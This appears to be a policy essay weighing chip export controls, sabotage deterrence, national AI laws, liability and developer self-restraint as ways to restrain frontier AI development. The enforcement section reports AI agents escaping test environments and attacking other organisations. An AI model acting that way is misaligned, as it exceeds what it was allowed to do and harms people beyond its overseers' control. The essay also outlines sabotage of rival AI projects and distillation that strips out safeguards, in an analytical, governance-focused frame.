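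The limit on renting applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of 750 H100s or H200s. The figures are consistent because Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast as H100s or H200s. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, and refusing to share that information with the supplier counts as a warning sign.

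At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 16 days, or match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 47 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to train a model that the treaty would forbid, without anyone needing a licence. But the threshold is probably meant to stop frontier training runs on many thousands of chips, and by that standard it is much stricter.

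The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, and a challenger could ask why BIS needed the bill if it already had the authority.

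### Copying a model without its chips

A developer short of chips can also learn from a competitor's model. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than discovering the same methods from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling another company's model usually breaks that company's terms of service.

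Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict chip controls, so its figures deserve some caution until outsiders can check them.

Chip controls do not prevent distillation, because the stronger model runs on its owner's machines. A model trained on its outputs may not learn to refuse the requests that the original refused, so a reckless developer can gain a careful developer's capability without the safeguards. The copier still needs its own chips and has to wait until it can use the stronger model, so distillation is better for narrowing a lead than for overtaking the leader.

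Developers can check customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns of questions and hide more of a model's reasoning. Governments can also order them to shut foreigners out, but to comply with the American order of June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off its American users too. Even with reliable identity checks, someone copying a model could work through an American front company. Keeping the best models inside the company would stop distillation, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to examine them.

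### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think denying chips to a great power is enough to restrain it. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would alarm its rivals whether or not it could control the result, because they would face either a dominant enemy or an AI that nobody could stop. The rivals would prefer to disable the project, and if the state knows this, it has little reason to pursue superintelligence.

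They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened actions would start with spying and secret tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists by default. They do not expect it to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to develop inspections.

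Superintelligence would be so valuable that only a high chance of successful sabotage would deter a state from trying to build it. Suppose a state values superintelligence at *B*, the attempt costs *C*, and rivals would disable the project with probability *q*. The attempt is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *C*, so deterrence requires *q* to be above 1 − *C*/*B*. If superintelligence is worth ten times the cost of the attempt, rivals must have a more than 90% chance of stopping the project. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence will value it less, so a lower chance of sabotage will deter it.

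Rivals can reach such odds only if they recognise a dangerous project, learn of it in time and have a way to stop it. The state they attack must also limit its response, or the attack could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

### Deciding what to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary AI services alone and attack only "destabilizing" projects. Their clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

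A fully automated laboratory would be a recognisable red line, but developers hand research over to AI gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that today's use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this process. An American official could honestly call a project ordinary software development while a Chinese official saw the same project as preparation for an intelligence recursion.

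Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the project complied, though they describe this idea as speculative. Inspections might work, but they would require much of the same verification as a treaty.

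Their account also leaves the decision to the most alarmed government, because a state should expect sabotage if any rival finds its project unacceptably risky. The unilateralist's curse therefore also applies to attacks. If five states could sabotage a project and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it intolerable, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 41%. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may accept that risk, but the resulting peace would still be tense.

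### Finding the project in time

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre but not whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Two governments looking at the same evidence could disagree about who is ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply the missing information. They say a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That is plausible for commercial companies, but the most important case is a secret state project, which would be harder to spy on.

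They think full protection against a superpower's spies is unrealistic, since it would take years and drive away foreign talent. They note that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. This is a good reason to doubt that the United States could hide a project from China, but a weaker reason to doubt that China could hide one from the United States, because a Chinese state laboratory would depend much less on foreign staff.

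### Stopping it without starting a war

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack. If its owners learned to block sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that complete protection would be extremely difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Training runs are also unpredictable enough for an attack to pass as an ordinary fault.

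The last point helps a saboteur but weakens deterrence, because a government that blames bad luck will try again. An attack works as a warning only if the victim at least suspects sabotage, and a victim that suspects sabotage may retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks are dangerous because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems.

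Sabotage would also have to keep working. If it has an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, a state that makes five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The worm delayed Iran's program, but Iran repaired the damage and continued enriching, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

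To keep an attack from growing into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain their escalation ladders in advance and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce deaths and misunderstandings, but the attacked government would still have to decide whether to accept the loss. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, but this holds only as long as cyberattacks remain effective.

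There is some historical reason to doubt that a great power would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders accepted a new nuclear rival rather than attack China, which was much weaker then than it is today. They might act differently if they thought their survival was at stake, but an uncertain threat may not deter a government that badly wants advanced AI.

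### When denial provokes the rival

Denial and sabotage also work against each other. Amodei wants democracies to keep a clear lead, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack a state that tries to turn its lead into dominance. The better American chip controls work, the more reason China has to sabotage American data centres, and the fewer Chinese data centres the United States can threaten in return. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by aiming their controls mainly at terrorists and small hostile states, and they want China to track its own chips too. But they want inspectors to stop chips from being smuggled into China. Nobody knows how large an American lead Beijing would tolerate.

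Critics of denial add that it makes a rival less willing to accept common limits. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who called the November rule "economic coercion" and said it went against an understanding between the two countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American campaign to win such a race could turn China into the competitor the United States fears.

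Supporters of denial have two replies. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that enemies have cooperated on dangerous materials before, out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons. The other reply is that a country cut off from chips would gain from an agreement that restored its supply, as the draft treaty would do under supervision.

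Events since the November rule give each side some support. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two presidents met in Shenzhen the same week the rule came out, and that China promised more cooperation on AI. No major breakthrough followed. Chip controls evidently did not stop the two countries from talking, but there is no sign so far that they have made China more willing to accept limits.

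The bargaining argument is strongest while China still needs foreign chips. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace their American suppliers, so an offer of access will probably be worth less each year. Washington would also need to name the limits it wants in exchange. It eased restrictions on H200 sales in January 2026 and tightened the rules in November, during a public quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce departments, but it made both changes for reasons unrelated to such a bargain.

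### A downloaded model

Export controls and sabotage do little to stop a group that downloads an open-weight model. Someone else has already trained the model, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-V3 fits on one server with eight H200s, which has about 1% of the computing power at which the new rental limit begins. Smaller models run on a good home computer. Officials are unlikely to notice someone buying this hardware, and sabotaging one copy of a model would leave the others intact.

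Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so chip controls can delay new ones somewhat. But the controls can't undo past releases, and better algorithms will let developers make dangerous models with fewer chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model that could help people build weapons of mass destruction might be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to use it for a biological attack. They want two safeguards that a threat to bomb data centres does not provide: states would agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, and companies would protect their weights from terrorists and from employees who believe that all models should be free.

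American policy has loosened in this area. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government had never enforced that control, and it exempted weights that were already published.

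## The case for national laws acting separately

A government can regulate the developers inside its borders and the products its residents buy without a treaty. Supporters of separate national laws point out that most frontier developers work in the United States or China, and that most want customers in rich markets such as the European Union. A few well-enforced laws could therefore cover most dangerous development, even if the governments never negotiated with one another.

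Such laws could reduce the risk considerably even if they don't cover every developer. In the ten-developer example, suppose they cover eight developers and cut each one's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.1%, while the other two stay at 1%. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years falls from 63% to about 25%. If one of the two developers not covered is the reckless one, at 5% a year, the ten-year chance is about 50%, compared with 76% without any laws.

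### Duties at home and conditions for selling abroad

The most direct method is to legally require domestic developers to take precautions, for example to test a model before release, protect its weights from theft and report accidents. A government has the most power over these companies because it can question their staff, inspect their offices and take them to court.

A country can also make safeguards a condition of entering its market, which binds foreign developers too. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, and other governments sometimes copy the rules. The effect should be strongest for safeguards built in during training, since a developer trains a model once for all its customers. It should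 be weaker for filters and customer checks, which a company can switch off country by country.

An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 shows how such a condition works. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company may not offer an image generator in the EU if it foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks adequate safeguards against this. Contract terms forbidding misuse are unlikely to count as adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Legislators could write a similar rule for models that help people make weapons.

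### What the EU and the American states require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

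The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so individual states have acted. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because they can cover unreleased models. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will have to send that state a similar summary every three months, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois goes further on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits of safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

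| Law | Developers with the main duties | Reporting or outside checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Serious incident reports and Commission evaluations | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Companies with models above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
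| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The American laws mostly regulate disclosure and leave each developer to decide how much danger is acceptable. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model. Audits would show whether the company followed its framework, but not necessarily whether the framework was good enough.

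The penalties also differ widely. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it $300 million. Even that may not deter a developer willing to gamble. If it expects a 20% chance of being fined, the expected cost of breaking the rules is $60 million, which it may accept to release a product before a rival does, though losing access to the market would hurt it much more.

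### China's rules on release and export

China's main rules on releasing models, which date from 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. A company could probably satisfy them without testing whether its model can plan a cyberattack.

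In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that target dangerous abilities more directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a ban on exporting AI technology that writes malicious software and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for powerful tools that find software vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders use them too. They would also need one for the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, containing at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

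The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep such technology away from malicious groups and under human control. It may also want to protect a growing industry. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a consultant who noticed that the wider proposal targets industries where China has a growing lead.

These are export controls, so they would not stop a Chinese company from building and using a malware generator at home. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and the ministry plans to grant automatic licences for open-source releases of technology on the restricted list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The controls were still a proposal in early December, but exporters have had to register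 transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have apparently not yet fined a frontier developer under any of these laws, though the EU has come closest. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents left test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January, but the Commission has confirmed only the requests.

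Any case could depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, the Commission will have little power over a developer's riskiest experiments.

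It also has few people to do the work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post.

California's law is harder to judge from outside because developers' incident reports are confidential. The state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027.

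The fastest intervention came under a different kind of law. An American order based on national-security powers led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days, and the government lifted the order after the company added safeguards, according to a video published with *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). A determined home government can evidently change a frontier developer's behaviour within weeks. But the government acted without a published safety standard, so other developers learned little about what they should do differently.

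### Making recklessness expensive

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer took too little care. Strict liability removes that requirement, so a victim of a defective product only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

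The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred developers from arguing in their defense in court that the AI acted on its own.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion, but the owners can lose only $5 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million. They have no financial reason to spend more than $50 million to remove the risk, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society.

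Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap. An insurer would charge more for a model with poor safeguards and might refuse to cover a reckless developer, which would block the release of its model. The United States has long required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for large accidents. But AI insurers have no past catastrophes on which to base their prices, and none could pay for the worst ones.

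Victims also have to find out whom to sue. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-written virus may never learn which model wrote it. Liability therefore works best for large but survivable accidents involving companies that can pay damages, and it does little about anonymous attackers or anything close to human extinction.

### A model posted online

Suppose a Chinese company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, then posts the weights on a public website. A week later, after thousands of people have copied the files, researchers discover that the model is very good at finding weaknesses in the software that runs power grids.

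China's 2023 rules apply if the company also offers the model to the public in China. Under the proposed export controls, the model would be large enough to need a licence, but an open release might qualify for an automatic one. Once the weights were public, other people could transfer them under the exemption for published technology.

The California and New York laws don't cover the company, because the model used only a fifth of the computation at which those laws start to apply. Illinois's law, which was modelled on theirs, probably doesn't cover the company either. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October 2026, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. The American laws therefore don't cover China's strongest open-weight models, at least for now.

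The AI Act applies if the company offers the model in the EU, and a free download can count as an offer. The act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. The company should have appointed a representative in the EU and assessed the danger before release. The Commission could now test the weights without the company's help, demand its safety documents, fine it, and order it to withdraw the model. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the company had no European assets, but if it also sold access in Europe, the Commission could threaten that business.

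Officials could ask the website to remove the files, and could stop European companies from selling products built on the model. Those steps would keep the model out of many lawful products but would not erase a copy on a criminal's computer. To do that, the police would first have to find the criminal. Licence terms would not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence banned such use.

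Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so the law has to work before release, by making the company test the model and decide not to publish it. Punishing the company afterwards may influence its next release, or a competitor's, but the first model will remain available.

### If the developer moves

Relocating is difficult for AI developers, which weakens the usual objection that strict national laws will drive them somewhere more lenient. A company can easily move its office, but moving its researchers is harder, and a new data centre can take years to build. American chip controls also apply abroad, so a company can't assume that a more lenient country will be able to supply its hardware.

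Developers gain much less by relocating if they must still meet conditions to access the market they left. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. China has shown that it will intervene even after a company moves abroad. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. Under the proposed controls, similar deals would need an export licence.

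A company could instead leave the market with the strict law. Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, warns in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. That threat is more credible from a small company than a large one. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose $2 billion a year by leaving, whereas a start-up with few European customers would lose very little. A group that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and a company that uses its best model only for its own research doesn't need customers for it. Relocation is therefore a weak objection to national laws on large commercial services, but a serious one to laws on open-weight releases and secret projects.

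### Whether strict or lenient rules spread

Governments might also compete to attract developers by lowering their standards, and there are signs of this. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled. President Trump had already ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

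Laws aimed at frontier developers have moved the other way. New York set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and Illinois added audits. China's proposal uses the same 10²⁶ figure as California and New York, and its commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

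The difference may be that frontier laws affect only a handful of rich companies, while Colorado's law affected many ordinary businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests they could accept its requirements. That is encouraging for compliance, but it is also a reason to doubt that the law requires much they would not have done anyway. Disclosure rules have spread easily so far, but rules that block a profitable release would be a better test of how easily frontier laws spread.

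### Projects beyond the law

National laws are almost impossible to enforce against a group that hides its identity, and a government is unlikely to prosecute its own secret project. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A state-backed developer may also receive money, chips and legal protection from the authorities that would otherwise regulate it. If the tenth developer in the example is such a project, domestic law could make the other nine safer but leave most of the danger in place.

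Supporters reply that separate laws can prepare the way for an agreement that covers governments themselves. Regulators gain experience in testing models, auditors learn what to look for, and officials can compare incidents across countries that define them the same way. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other American states through a platform that financial regulators already use. National governments could later exchange some of the same information.

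In the United States, the states have written the AI laws, but only the federal government can make treaties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create federal rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its original text would have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. With that change, the bill would give the federal government a national law to bring to international negotiations without weakening existing state laws.

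## The case for safety awareness among developers

Most American AI laws let each developer decide how much danger to accept, and no law does much to stop a group that works in secret. Some people therefore rely on developers' own judgement, arguing that those who understand what their systems could do will restrain themselves because a disaster would harm them too.

The argument from self-interest is strongest for the worst disasters. Liability does little to prevent disasters that would leave nobody alive to collect damages, but those are the ones that give developers the most reason to fear for their own lives. Self-interest does less to prevent harm to strangers, since a developer may lose very little when someone uses its model to attack a hospital in another country.

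Awareness of the risk can correct a careless developer, but supporters of self-restraint also have to explain why a developer that knows the risk and gambles anyway would give up the chance to win.

### From knowing to acting

The most direct way to stop reckless development is to convince the people in charge of the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A chief executive who believes this can delay a release or pay for more testing without waiting for a law. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both men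 still run companies that develop frontier AI, so a leader's belief in the danger doesn't determine what the company does.

Employees can object, refuse a task or resign. They have some power because frontier developers depend on a few thousand specialists who are hard to replace. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

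A profession can also develop norms that outlast any one employer. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,250 researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. The signatories wrote that the world may need more time but lacks the technical and political tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the US government to help create a way of stopping, which is a much weaker norm than the one microbiologists set in 1974 when they stopped their own experiments.

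Shared safety research reduces the time a company loses by being careful. If one company spends six months inventing a safeguard and publishes it, a competitor may be able to copy it in two weeks. This helps even if the competitor cares little about safety, since adding the safeguard now delays the competitor by two weeks instead of six months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, recommend joint work of this kind, but they warn that competition law, trade secrets and security concerns hinder it. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

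Customers and insurers can give developers a financial reason to be careful. A bank can refuse to buy a system without seeing its test results, and an insurer can charge a careless developer more. But Askell and colleagues point out that most buyers cannot judge how safe a complex AI system is. Much of the harm from an unsafe system would also fall on people who never bought it. Customers are therefore more likely to punish a developer whose chatbot embarrasses them than one whose model slightly raises the risk of a pandemic.

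### When companies cooperate

Every company might prefer a world in which all of them were careful, while each still gains by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, and it can do so while competing hard on everything else. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

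- The company trusts its rivals to be careful too.
- It expects to gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- It loses little if it is careful and a rival is not.
- It gains little by rushing while its rivals are careful.
- It expects to lose a lot if everyone rushes.

An example with invented payoffs shows how awareness affects these conditions.

| What the company does | Value to it if the rival is careful | Value to it if the rival rushes |
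|---|---|---|
| Develops carefully | 10 | 2 |
| Rushes, overlooking the danger | 12 | 5 |
| Rushes, understanding the danger | 8 | 3 |

A company that overlooks the danger will rush whatever its rival does, because it expects a payoff of 12 rather than 10 if the rival is careful, and 5 rather than 2 if the rival rushes. A company that understands the danger expects less from rushing: 8 if the rival is careful and 3 if the rival rushes. If *p* is the probability that its rival is careful, it does better by being careful when 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. A company that is aware of the danger therefore needs only moderate trust in its rival to choose to be careful, whereas no amount of trust would be enough without that awareness.

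Awareness can also work against cooperation, because a company that takes the danger seriously has more reason to fear a reckless rival getting ahead. If that fear lowers the value of being careful against a rushing rival from 2 to −3, the company needs to be 75% sure that its rival will also be careful before it holds back. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that when companies disagree about the risk, the cautious ones trust the others less and expect more harm from losing to them. A developer who believes that AI might kill everyone can therefore conclude that it should build it first.

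Companies can build trust more easily when they compete repeatedly, because a company that cheats on one model can expect its rivals to retaliate on the next. This deterrent weakens if AI progress becomes so fast that one release decides the outcome. Rushing also helps a company only if moving first is an advantage, which Askell and colleagues do not take for granted. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they often do better than the leader.

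Like AI developers, drug companies profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. They also compare two voluntary schemes. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Unlike the chemical scheme, the nuclear one has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties. This weakens the case for relying on developers' awareness alone.

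### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

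A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing. Its limit depends on what the rival would do:

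1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*.
2. Overtaking would therefore be worth about *s* − *D* to the rival, which is its chance of success.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival.
4. The rival holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can thus maintain safety of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it can maintain only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the technology and the lead stay the same but the rival is more willing to accept defeat, so that enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can maintain safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

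Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also find that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and that danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, so funders could favour research in which cutting corners saves little time.

### A rival that underestimates the danger

Both teams in the paper judge the danger correctly. In the following extension, which is not in the paper, the leader still does, but the rival's estimate is only a fraction *k* of the true risk. If the true chance of disaster is 40% and *k* is 0.5, the rival believes it is 20%.

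1. The rival thinks that a leader with safety *s* will succeed with probability 1 − *k*(1 − *s*). It values holding back at (1 − *e*) times that probability.
2. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *D*. It thinks it would then succeed with probability 1 − *k*(1 − *s* + *D*).
3. It holds back if the first value is at least as large as the second, which requires *kD* ≥ *e*[1 − *k*(1 − *s*)].
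4. Solving for *s* gives *s* ≤ 1 − 1/*k* + *D*/*e*.
5. The rival cannot cut its safety below zero, so it can never overtake a leader whose safety is *D* or less. The leader can therefore always afford *D*.

The level of safety the leader can maintain is the larger of *D* and 1 − 1/*k* + *D*/*e*, again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when the lead is 0.2.

| Rival's enmity | Sees all of the risk (*k* = 1) | Sees 80% of it (*k* = 0.8) | Sees half of it (*k* = 0.5) |
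|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leader understands the danger perfectly in every case but still takes an 80% risk in half of them. The rival's beliefs limit how cautious the leader can be. At an enmity of 0.25, a rival that sees less than 62.5% of the risk is as dangerous as a fully hostile one.

Awareness makes no difference in the top row, where the rival hates losing so much that it would race anyway, or in the bottom row, where the rival minds losing so little that it doesn't need to be frightened out of racing. It matters most when rivals are moderately hostile, and even then a small gap in awareness is harmful. This gives some support to the case for awareness, provided that someone also reduces the hostility.

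Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and described a different problem at each. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, more information might change OpenAI's behaviour, but Anthropic would need a different rival or a longer lead to change its own. However, one former employee's impression is weak evidence about either company.

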